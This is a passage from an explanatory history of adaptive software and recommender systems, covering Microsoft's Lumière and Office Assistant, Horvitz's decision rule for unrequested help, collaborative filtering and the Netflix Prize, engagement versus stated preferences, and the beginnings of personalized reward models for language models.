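- the content of the document and what the user does with it.

The first versions of Lumière mostly left out the last class because it requires a good deal of knowledge about the document's subject.

To record events such as the opening of a particular menu, the researchers needed a special version of Excel, which they obtained with the Excel team's help. Even this version could not detect that a user was searching. The researchers then wrote a small language for defining clues as patterns of events, such as a pause of a set number of seconds after scrolling. It could lengthen or shorten the time limits to suit a user's normal working speed.

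Lumière used a Bayesian network to draw its conclusions. Such a network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones influence which, with probabilities attached. In one small part of Lumière's network, a user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether she needs help. If she does, she is more likely to pause and to have searched the menus recently, but she may also pause because she is distracted.

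To see how the clues combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that a user needs help 10 per cent of the time. She pauses 60 per cent of the time when she needs help and 20 per cent when she does not. She searches the menus 50 per cent of the time when she needs help and 10 per cent when she does not. By Bayes' rule, the formula used in knowledge tracing, a pause raises the probability that she needs help to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 per cent. If she has also been searching the menus, it rises to 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.075), or about 63 per cent. In Lumière, experts supplied the probabilities. The network for Excel covered about 40 problems. The program also recognized about 600 words, and when a user typed a question, it combined the probabilities suggested by the words with those from the network.

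A person's goals in a spreadsheet can change within minutes, so a menu search from a while ago is poor evidence of what she wants now. For certain clues, experts therefore set a horizon, the time or number of actions during which the clue keeps its full weight, and a rate at which it fades afterwards. With a half-life of ten actions, for instance, a clue would have a quarter of its weight left twenty actions after the horizon. A fuller model would link the user's goals at each moment to her goals just before, but it would need much more computation.

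Competence changes more slowly, and Lumière kept a lasting profile of it on the user's computer. The profile listed key tasks the user had completed and help topics she had read, and the program used this record to adjust its probabilities. It could therefore become less likely to suggest help with charts to someone who had already made several. Users could also state their own skill level.

### When to offer help unasked

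Lumière worked out what help a user might need and estimated the probability that she would welcome help at that moment. If this probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the most likely topics. In one demonstration, the window appeared after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

The window had a slider, which Horvitz calls a volume control in *Lumiere Project*, that changed the threshold and ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". Users could keep typing without closing the window, and if they ignored it, it disappeared with the words "Sorry for the Bother". Lumière did not offer unrequested help again until its list of most likely topics had changed. It could also save its suggestions for the end of the session and recommend reading.

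Eric Horvitz, who led the research, explained the reasoning behind such a threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The program can act or not, and the user may or may not want the service, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a value to the user. The program should choose the option with the higher average value, given the probability that she wants the service.

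The rule is easier to see if the four values are grouped in pairs. Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Let B be the benefit of a right offer, the difference it makes to a user who wants help. Let C be the cost of a wrong offer to a user who does not. Compared with staying quiet, the average gain from making an offer is:

gain = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The offer is worthwhile if the gain is above zero, so p × B must be greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore:

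p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a user is searching Excel's menus for a way to make a chart, and the right advice would save her 120 seconds while an unwanted window would waste 10. The threshold for offering help is then 10 / 130, or about 0.08. If the program estimates a 30 per cent chance that she wants help, an offer saves her 36 − 7 = 29 seconds on average, so the program should make it. But if she is in the middle of a difficult calculation, the interruption might waste 60 seconds. The threshold is then 60 / 180, or 0.33, and the same offer loses her 6 seconds on average. Horvitz also argues that the more deeply a user is concentrating on something else, the higher the probability that she wants help should be before the program acts.

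When someone types "Dear Ann" in a word processor, the program can be almost certain that she is writing a letter, but it still has to estimate p, the probability that she wants help. Suppose one letter writer in ten wants help, and that the offer saves those people 40 seconds and wastes 10 seconds for everyone else. The threshold for offering help is then 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2, but p is only 0.1, so the offer wastes an average of 5 seconds per letter, even though the program is always right about what the user is doing. If she has already turned the offer down five times, p is even lower.

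A program can also ask before acting. If the user doesn't want the action, a question annoys her less than the action would, but if she does want it, asking helps her less than acting right away. Horvitz's rule then has two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting. He used it in LookOut, a program that read the user's incoming e-mail and estimated the probability p that she would want to put something in her calendar. Suppose that opening the calendar saves 20 seconds if she wants it and wastes 10 if she does not, while asking saves 15 and wastes 3. LookOut should do nothing if p is below 3 / 18, or 0.17, ask if p is between that and 7 / 12, or 0.58, and open the calendar without asking if p is higher.

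LookOut had other ways to make its mistakes less disruptive. If it could not work out the day of a meeting from a message, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing the day. It also waited before offering help, and waited longer for longer messages, because Horvitz had found that users wanted to finish reading first.

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to supply B and C. Horvitz let users set these values or set the thresholds directly, which is nearly equivalent, since a threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrong offer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. He reports no test of whether LookOut left its users better off. The rule also values each offer separately, although a tip that is mildly annoying once may be infuriating the fiftieth time. Today's assistants face the same choice when deciding whether to bring up a remembered preference that nobody asked about.

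### What Microsoft put into Office 97

The Office Assistant covered far more ground than the prototype but kept much less of its reasoning. The comparison below follows the Lumière researchers' own account:

| | Lumière for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Lasting profile of the user | Yes | No |
| User's competence | Affects the advice | Plays no part |
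| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Interpreted without them |
| Inferred help | Offered unasked if probable enough, or on request | On request only |

The last row is puzzling, because people remember the Assistant above all for appearing when they had not asked for it.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives the product team's account in his history *Hardcore Software*. Office had so many commands that users relied on whichever colleague had mastered it, and customers requested features it already had. His team wanted to build that colleague into the software. It would understand questions in ordinary language, watch what the user was doing and have a friendly personality.

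The hardest part was working out from users' actions what help they needed. According to Sinofsky, the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time", because Office offered too many choices at any moment for the program to guess helpfully. But he considered one particular tip the real mistake. If a user started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant appeared and said, "Looks like you're trying to write a letter." Accepting the offer opened a very complicated series of screens with options that mostly went unused. The team had thought the tip would be acceptable because Word already displayed a similar one in a yellow bar at the top of the screen.

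Horvitz explains that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules on top of the Bayesian system, which made the character appear with tips. The Bayesian part ran only when the user turned to the Assistant. The researchers had worried that this plan would distract people, and had hoped that later versions would use their method for deciding when to interrupt. Jameson (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, gives the same explanation and adds that the rules ignored the user's competence and willingness to be interrupted.

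This fits Sinofsky's description, since a simple rule can detect a fixed sequence of keystrokes, and the yellow bar shows that Word could do so without probabilities. The letter tip was therefore not a failure of Bayesian inference. It was usually right about the user's goal, because most people who type "Dear Ann" are writing a letter. Horvitz and colleagues had distinguished goals from needs, meaning the information or help that would make a goal easier to reach. The rule detected the goal, and Word then offered help without checking whether the user needed it. A lasting profile could have recorded that a user had written forty letters without help, but Office 97 did not have one.

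Sinofsky may still be right that the inference was inadequate for the help people did ask for. The system had to choose among thousands of goals based on a few recent actions, even though experts watching the whole screen had struggled to infer users' goals in a handful of Excel tasks. Neither side published figures showing how often the help was right.

Both sides were also defending their own work. Sinofsky recalls being hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that the Assistant had failed because Office used too little of that technology. The claim goes beyond the evidence, because the public never used the complete Lumière. Lumière's threshold and slider would probably have prevented many unwanted tips, though partly because users could have turned the Assistant down until it hardly ever appeared.

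### The character

The Assistant's manner caused trouble as well as its timing. Microsoft had relied on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, who argued that people treat computers and other media much as they treat people. The Office team hoped that a character would make asking for help less intimidating. It also used the character to deliver routine messages, such as the prompt to save a file, so users saw it even when they needed no help.

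Luke Swartz investigated the result in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, his undergraduate thesis at Stanford. He interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen helpers to find out whether the idea or Microsoft's execution was at fault. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he blamed both. He concluded that people want to feel in control of their software and expect a helper to observe human etiquette, and that Clippy failed on both counts. Like Sinofsky, he named the unrequested letter tip as Clippy's main fault. Some of the users he studied, though, found the character helpful or entertaining.

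Swartz also found that people's reactions depended on a helper's appearance, behaviour and label, and that these factors interacted. Ladders, a careers website, quotes his argument that users expect more of software that acts like a person than it can deliver. Jameson makes the same criticism of lifelike characters in general. If Nass and Reeves were right, the tendency that should have made Clippy approachable would also have led people to judge it as they would a colleague and soon find it rude for offering to help with every letter.

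Microsoft knew early on that the Office Assistant was a problem. Nass recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that the company asked him in 1998 for evidence that the character could be improved. Microsoft kept the Assistant for one more release and retired it in the next.

### SwiftFile and cheap mistakes

At about the same time, IBM researchers built SwiftFile, first called MailCat, which helped people sort their e-mail into folders. It put three buttons above each message, labelled with the folders where the user was most likely to want it, and one click filed the message. SwiftFile was wrong quite often but bothered hardly anyone. If all three guesses were wrong, the user ignored them and filed the message in the usual way.

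The program learned from the words in messages the user had already filed. Most people had folders full of examples, so this largely avoided a cold start. The program updated itself whenever the user filed a new message. Segal and Kephart stress in *Incremental Learning in SwiftFile* that this updating is necessary because people constantly create, delete and rearrange folders.

Segal and Kephart (1999) tested the method in *MailCat* by simulating its guesses on the mailboxes of six people, who had between 14 and 66 folders each. With one button, it would have named the right folder for 60 to 81 per cent of messages, depending on the person. With three buttons, the range was 80 to 98 per cent. Two of the six were Segal and Kephart themselves, and Kephart's mailbox had the lowest score. Jameson notes that such a simulation has an advantage over watching people use the program. Someone in a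 hurry may click on a suggested folder she would not have chosen herself, and the guess would then count as correct, much as the Excel experts took users' curiosity for confirmation.

Horvitz's rule explains why the buttons worked well. Suppose a right guess saves 5 seconds and glancing at wrong ones takes a fifth of a second. The buttons are then worth showing if the probability of a right guess is above 0.2 / 5.2, or about 0.04, which it nearly always is. If the program files messages itself, a right guess saves about the same time, but the user may spend two minutes looking for a misfiled message, so the threshold rises to 120 / 125, or 0.96. Even in the best mailbox, only 81 per cent of first guesses were right, and a program that files messages itself gets no second or third guess. Segal and Kephart chose to assist with filing instead of automating it to avoid any harm to users.

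SwiftFile's task was also easier than the Office Assistant's. A user with a message open would probably file it, and SwiftFile had many earlier examples of the same decision. The Assistant had to work out from scratch what an unfamiliar user was trying to do. Even so, the letter tip would have done much less damage as a button that people could ignore. SwiftFile lasted, and HCL's *Using SwiftFile* still explains the three buttons to users of its Notes e-mail software.

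### Direct control or delegation

In January 1997, the month Office 97 came out, Shneiderman and Maes debated whether software should act on its own initiative. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from that debate and from a second one in March.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His example was FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind until only a few were left. FilmFinder needed no model of users' tastes because they did the filtering themselves. Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who understand a system and can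 predict what it will do can take responsibility for the results, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer for mistakes that programmers or operators have made.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, which she defined as programs that model a user's habits and interests, act without waiting for instructions and adapt as those interests change. One such agent, Letizia, tracked what a person read on the web and searched ahead through the links on the current page for anything likely to interest them. Maes thought that the web was too large, disorganized and changeable for anyone to display it as neatly as 1,500 films, and that most new computer users would have little training. She argued that overloaded people have to delegate, and said she would not want to repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for doing so.

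Shneiderman replied with the example of his own camera, whose automatic focus Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. Most of the pictures someone had taken with it during the debate turned out blurred, because the photographer did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. He argued that people need some understanding of an agent to use it well. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and overrule it, and one of her slides recommended letting them see their user model, as Kay's systems did.

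Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. He worked with professionals exploring well-organized data, while she worked with untrained people facing a disorderly web. Office fits neither case neatly. Its menus used direct manipulation, but by Sinofsky's account they had grown so long that many people could no longer find what they needed. Adding sliders would not have helped, so Shneiderman's approach offered no ready solution to the problem that had led Microsoft to build the Assistant.

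When an audience member asked about medical systems and aircraft cockpits, Maes said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she doubted that agents could always be right. Shneiderman said that in emergencies people switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, even ones that might have helped.

Maes and Shneiderman came closest to agreement over Firefly, a website from Maes's company that recommended entertainment such as films. Maes said that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible. Shneiderman had searched the Firefly site for its agents and found instead a pleasant set of things to click on, with collaborative filtering underneath. He accepted that a system might adapt out of sight as long as what the user saw and controlled stayed predictable.

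## GroupLens and the Netflix Prize

The collaborative filtering behind Firefly used little of what earlier systems recorded about people. Grundy needed descriptions of readers and books in the same vocabulary, and Rich wrote the underlying stereotypes by hand. A collaborative filter needs only a table of ratings, with a row for each person and a column for each item. The table does not record whether a film is a thriller or a viewer is a student. The program predicts the missing ratings, and a person's row is the only user model it starts from.

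The term "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an earlier system that let people attach opinions to documents so that others could filter by them. A reader could ask for articles that a particular colleague had described as excellent, but she had to know already that his judgement suited her. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a program that used ratings to work out whose judgement suited each reader.

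### Predicting one person's rating from other people's

GroupLens helped people find articles on Usenet, a worldwide set of more than 8,000 discussion boards that carried over 100 megabytes of messages a day. After reading an article, users rated it from 1 to 5. Servers collected these ratings and displayed a predicted score beside each article the user had not yet read. People could rate under a pseudonym, because the system only had to identify which ratings came from the same person.

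It relies on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Suppose, with invented ratings, that GroupLens has to predict what Ann will think of article 4:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cara | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The program first measures how far Ann agrees with each of the others on the articles they have both rated. All three average 3 on articles 1 to 3. Ann's ratings differ from her average by +2, −2 and 0, Ben's by +1, −1 and 0, and Cara's by −1, 0 and +1. If a stands for Ann's differences and b for the other person's, the correlation between them is:

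r = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

For Ben this is 4 / √(8 × 2) = 1, which is perfect agreement. For Cara it is −2 / √(8 × 2) = −0.5, so she tends to disagree with Ann. The program then takes a weighted average of how much Ben and Cara liked article 4 compared with their own averages, using the correlations as weights. Ben rated it 1 above his average and Cara 2 below hers:

prediction = 3 + [1 × (+1) + (−0.5) × (−2)] / (1 + 0.5) = 3 + 2 / 1.5 ≈ 4.3

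The ordinary average of the two ratings is only 2.5. Cara's dislike raises the prediction because she and Ann tend to disagree. If Cara had given the article a 5, the prediction would have been 3.

The method compares each person's ratings with that person's own average, so it can handle both strict and generous raters. It can also handle someone who thinks that 1 is the best score, since that person's ratings will correlate negatively with those of everyone who shares their taste. But three shared articles are very little evidence. If two people have only two articles in common, their correlation will be +1 or −1 unless one of them gave both articles the same score. Resnick and colleagues also kept a separate table for each newsgroup, since two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes.

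Four people tried an early version at the University of Minnesota and said its predictions eventually matched their interests fairly closely but were not very useful at first. This was the cold start problem again, and it affected articles as well as people, because GroupLens could predict nothing about an article that nobody had rated. People also had little reason to rate an article first, since waiting for others' ratings took less effort. The testers soon dropped the busy newsgroup about films because none of them was willing to read a quarter of its messages. In the next published trial, Miller, Riedl and Konstan ran GroupLens for seven weeks with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles.

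### Matrix factorization

Correlations between people become unreliable when a catalogue is so large that most pairs of people have rated few of the same things. Matrix factorization avoids comparing people directly. It describes every user and every item by the same short list of numbers, called latent factors, and learns all of them from the ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the basic formula:

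predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The film's bias, bᵢ, is how far above or below that average people rate it, and the user's bias, bᵤ, is how generously that user rates films. The last term measures how well the film's factors, qᵢ, match the user's, pᵤ. The program calculates it by multiplying each of the film's numbers by the user's corresponding number and adding the results.

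Koren and colleagues illustrate the biases with a critical viewer called Joe. The average rating is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the first estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The example can be extended with two factors, romance and spectacle, whose values here are invented. *Titanic* has 0.8 and 0.5, and Joe, who dislikes romance but enjoys spectacle, has −1.0 and 0.4. The match is 0.8 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the prediction falls to 3.3. For an equally critical viewer with factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the match is +0.5 and the prediction is 4.4.

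In practice nobody chooses these numbers. The program looks for the ones that make the following total as small as possible:

sum over known ratings of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (sum of the squared factors and biases)

The second part is a penalty on large numbers, and the constant λ sets its strength. Without it, the program could fit a person's three known ratings perfectly and predict their other ratings badly.

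One way to find the numbers is to go through the ratings one at a time and make a small correction after each. If Joe gives *Titanic* 4 stars instead of the predicted 3.3, the error is 0.7. The program changes each of Joe's factors by a small fraction of the error multiplied by the film's matching factor, and changes the film's factors in the same way using Joe's. If the fraction is a tenth and we ignore the penalty, Joe's number for romance moves from −1.0 to −0.94 and the film's from 0.8 to 0.73. These changes, along with similar ones to the spectacle numbers, raise the prediction to 3.44. After many passes through the data, the errors stop shrinking.

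People can interpret the factors only afterwards, by looking at which films score high and low. When Koren and colleagues did this with Netflix's customer data, the first factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones, and *The Wizard of Oz* fell in the middle of both.

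The first factor looks rather like Rich's MAN and WOMAN stereotypes, although the program had no information about anyone's sex. According to its help pages, Netflix does not use age or gender in its recommendations today, but a system can still learn the patterns of taste that go with those labels without being given them. Learned factors have the advantage of placing a woman who likes violent films according to her own ratings, but they are much harder to dispute. A reader could tell Grundy that she was not religious, but few people could say whether −0.94 on an unnamed factor is right. Researchers have since used latent factors in reward models for individual users.

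### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict its customers' ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) describes the data as about 100 million ratings of some 18,000 films by 480,000 customers. A table with a cell for every pairing of customer and film would have 8.6 billion cells, about 99 per cent of them empty. Matrix factorization with 50 factors for each customer and each film summarizes this table in about 25 million numbers.

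Netflix kept back a further 2.8 million ratings and gave the teams only the customer, film and date for each. It scored their predictions by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. If a program is exactly right about half the ratings and one star out on the rest, its error is √0.5, or 0.71. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that Netflix had secretly divided the withheld ratings into two sets. It published each team's error on the quiz set but kept the results on the test set, which decided the prize, private so that teams could not win by tuning their programs to the published scores.

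Netflix's own program had an error of 0.9514 on the quiz set, so the target was 0.8563. More than 48,000 teams from 182 countries downloaded the data. Koren, Bell and Volinsky belonged to a team that led for much of the contest. It improved on Netflix's error by 8.43 per cent in 2007 and, after merging with another team, by 9.46 per cent in 2008. Its entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of matrix factorization.

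On 26 July 2009 another merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, submitted predictions with an error of 0.8567 on the test set, 10.06 per cent lower than that of Netflix's program on the same ratings. Twenty minutes later, a rival alliance called The Ensemble submitted an entry with the same error. Under the rules, the earlier submission won a tie.

Netflix never used the winning combination. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes the company's engineers, who had adopted two methods from earlier in the contest, a form of matrix factorization with an error of 0.8914 and a kind of neural network with an error of 0.8990. Blending them reduced the error to 0.88, about 7.5 per cent lower than the original program's. The engineers had to adapt both methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings, and they judged that the further gains from the winning combination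 did not justify the work of adopting it.

### What a star rating measures

The same person may not rate a film the same way twice, but the contest treated each rating as the truth about what they thought of it. Koren and colleagues suggest that a person's idea of an average film may drift from four stars to three, that people judge a film against others they have rated recently, and that another member of the household may be doing the rating. If a viewer would give a film 4 stars on one evening and 3 on another, the best prediction is 3.5, which will be half a star off every time. Some of the winning entry's error presumably came from this inconsistency, and no better model of taste could have removed that part.

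Koren and colleagues found that allowing for changes over time made their predictions considerably more accurate, but part of that improvement does not help with recommending. Joe's bias of −0.3 lowers every prediction for him by the same amount. A better estimate of how strict he is feeling this week would also shift all his predictions equally, so it would reduce the error without changing which film comes top of his list.

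The contest also tested predictions only on films that customers had chosen to watch and rate. A recommender has to choose among films the customer has not watched, and people's ratings of films they picked themselves are a biased guide to those. Resnick and colleagues had foreseen this problem in 1994 and planned a trial in which every participant would rate the same set of articles. Accuracy scores also give full credit for obvious predictions that don't help the customer, such as five stars for the sixth film in a series when she loved the first five.

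Finally, people may rate a film highly without wanting to watch it. Gizmodo quotes a 2013 interview in which Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Xavier Amatriain of Netflix compared *Schindler's List*, which people rate highly, with the silly comedy *Hot Tub Time Machine*. After a long day at work, a viewer may well prefer the comedy. They added that many ratings were "aspirational" and that many people who said they often watched foreign films or documentaries did not. A rating can therefore be an honest judgement of a film's quality and still be poor evidence of what to suggest on a given evening.

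### From ratings to viewing

Once Netflix began streaming films, it could see what people watched, for how long, on which device and which suggestions they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, report that the company still predicted star ratings but no longer relied mainly on them to choose which films to recommend. Its research suggested that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having considered 10 to 20 titles. The system therefore had to put something appealing on the first screen or two, which is a different problem from predicting a rating for every film in the catalogue.

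Netflix tested changes to its recommender by randomly assigning members to different versions for two to six months, then comparing how much they watched and how many cancelled. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that because members pay monthly and can easily leave, maximizing revenue is roughly the same as maximizing the value members get. They distrust intuition and customers' requests, since people ask for as much choice as possible but respond better to a few good suggestions.

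Their argument is reasonable for cancellations, because people think more carefully about whether to keep paying than about whether to press "play". But small changes in cancellations are hard to detect. If about half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs roughly two million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. It therefore relied heavily on viewing time, which rose and fell with retention. However, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge that counting hours gives far too much credit to long television series.

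It is also unclear whose tastes the system is measuring. Netflix allows up to five profiles per account, but in 2015 many profiles still had several users, and small children who watched the same film repeatedly distorted the recommendations. The system had adapted by offering a mixture of suggestions to suit the different people who might be watching. Any model built only from behaviour has this weakness, whereas Grundy asked users for their names.

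Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what all this work had achieved. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American members and checked it against an experiment that randomly changed which kinds of title people saw. They then simulated replacing the current recommender with simpler ones:

| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
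|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, as Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

By these figures, matrix factorization already provided about two-thirds of the current system's gain over showing everyone the same popular titles. The current system also spreads viewing over a wider range of titles. Moderately popular titles benefit most, because hits need little help and very obscure titles appeal to few people even when recommended. The researchers, all but one of whom worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, decline to make precise claims about the value to viewers.

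*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, a 2026 field experiment at Netflix, has a similar limit. It tested whether more relevant recommendations lead people to watch more and to rely more on the system's suggestions. Its measures included plays per visit and how often the first title played in a session was a recommended one. These can show that better recommendations change behaviour, but not whether viewers were glad of the change.

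### Learning from its own effects

A recommender influences the behaviour it learns from. Suppose two films appeal equally, and one in ten people who see either film on their home page plays it. If the system shows the first to 1,000 people and the second to 100, the first gets 100 plays and the second gets 10. A program that counts plays will rate the first film ten times as popular and show it even more widely. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt said in 2015 that Netflix had a strong feedback loop of this kind and that most of its statistical models did not account for it.

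The remedy is to work out what would have happened without the recommendation. In this example, dividing plays by the number of people who saw each film is enough. Real cases are harder because the system does not choose its audiences at random. Netflix therefore varies parts of its home page at random and learns from the differences, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026). In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system already in use at Netflix that estimates what the recommender would have done, and what people would have watched, if a particular title had been missing. They built it because clicks and views combine the effects of a title's quality, its position on the screen, its audience size and the recommender's choices.

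Resnick and colleagues had noticed a version of the problem in GroupLens. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, others will read it and correct the score with their own ratings. If the first few rate it too low, the people who would have liked it may never open it, leaving the score too low. Grundy had the same problem with readers it wrongly classified as disliking violence.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, found that the loop can also make a temporary change last. An online platform ran a campaign meant to promote social good, which changed what people did on the platform. The recommender could not distinguish behaviour caused by the campaign from other behaviour, so it learned from the new behaviour and began to select content that people found more engaging. Use of the platform rose and stayed higher after the campaign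 ended, which was the opposite of what the organizers wanted.

### Whether people want what they click on

Social media provide a harder test than films, because people can react to a post in seconds and usually pay nothing to stay. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm, and the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, among other things, whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

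Participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and they did not prefer its political tweets. Counting political and non-political tweets together, the algorithm's selection expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, that would move a tweet of average anger to about the 68th percentile. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues point out that randomized experiments at Twitter had found that the same algorithm increased the time people spent there, even though participants rated its selection barely better than a list in order of date.

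The study compared two selections of tweets for the same people, so differences between users cannot explain the result. But the participants were paid to evaluate tweets in a survey, and some may have said they did not want political quarrels only because that seemed the proper answer. Others may have meant it and still read them. The researchers then made a third selection from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the person's own politics.

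*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults. The news feeds that participants arranged for themselves had less in common with the engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were just a noisy measure of what people say they want, their own feeds should have been closer to the engagement-maximizing feed than random ones were. Unlike the Twitter study, this one found that people's own choices exposed them to opposing views about as often as the algorithm did. This may be partly because nearly a third of those interviewed were political independents.

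How a system asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), the system interviewed some people about what they wanted and built feeds from their answers. They preferred these feeds to a baseline 48 per cent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time. Others filled in structured settings by hand, and their feeds did not do reliably better than the baseline. People may therefore know what they want but be unable to express it through menus. Even after an interview, though, people sometimes preferred the baseline, so what they ask for is not an infallible guide.

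Companies can combine evidence from users' behaviour with their stated views. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts, and that ranking by these predictions can improve retention. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites research in which questionnaires matched users' preferences better than behaviour did, but notes that answers are scarce. Clicks are much more plentiful because few users fill in questionnaires. Clicks can predict what people will do, and stated views help to decide which predictions to act on, as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's pantry example.

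### Identifying people from their ratings

Netflix replaced customers' names with numbers before releasing the contest data. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that customers could still be identified. Someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings, even if two were wrong, and the dates to within two weeks could pick out that customer's record 99 per cent of the time. For 68 per cent of customers, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough.

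This is possible because the table is mostly empty. Each person has rated only a few hundred of the thousands of films, so hardly any two people have similar rows, and a rating of an obscure film narrows the search further. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with public reviews by about fifty users of the Internet Movie Database and found two almost certain matches. Anyone who made such a match would also see the person's private ratings, which might suggest their politics, religion or sexuality.

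In December 2009 several customers sued Netflix. One was a mother who had not come out as a lesbian and feared that her ratings would reveal it. Netflix was planning a second contest, using data that would include customers' age, sex and postcode, and the US Federal Trade Commission raised privacy concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the contest.

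## Reward models fitted to individual users

Netflix could predict a customer's opinion of a film because thousands of other people had rated the same film. A language model writes a new answer nearly every time, so usually nobody has rated it before. To suit the model's answers to one person's tastes, a developer needs a reward model, a program that estimates how much that person will like a new answer.

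### How a preference becomes a number

Decision theorists were already turning preferences into numbers. In the 1970s Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out methods for decisions that involve several aims at once, such as where to build an airport. In the simplest, additive utility, you score each option on each attribute, multiply the score by a weight for how much the attribute matters to the person, and add the results:

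utility = w₁ × (score on attribute 1) + w₂ × (score on attribute 2) + …

Suppose Ann cares about detail (weight 0.7) and friendliness (weight 0.3). Answer A scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for friendliness, so its utility is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Answer B scores 0.3 and 1.0, which gives 0.51, so Ann should prefer A. For someone with the opposite weights, A comes to 0.41 and B to 0.79. The sum is valid only if the value of one attribute does not depend on the others. If Ann likes a friendly tone in a short answer but finds it tiresome in a long one, no single weight for friendliness is right for both.

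Few people could state their weights, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that links such choices to scores. If r stands for an option's score, then:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. The higher-scored option has a 73 per cent probability if the difference is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 2. To estimate scores from people's choices, a program looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

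A reward model is a neural network that calculates a score, r, from the text of a question and an answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how to train and use one in three steps. People choose the better of two summaries of the same online post, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns by trial and reward to write summaries that score well. Developers later trained chat assistants in much the same way. They can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score.

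### One model for opposite tastes

Reward models are usually trained on all users' choices pooled together, without information about who made each choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones.

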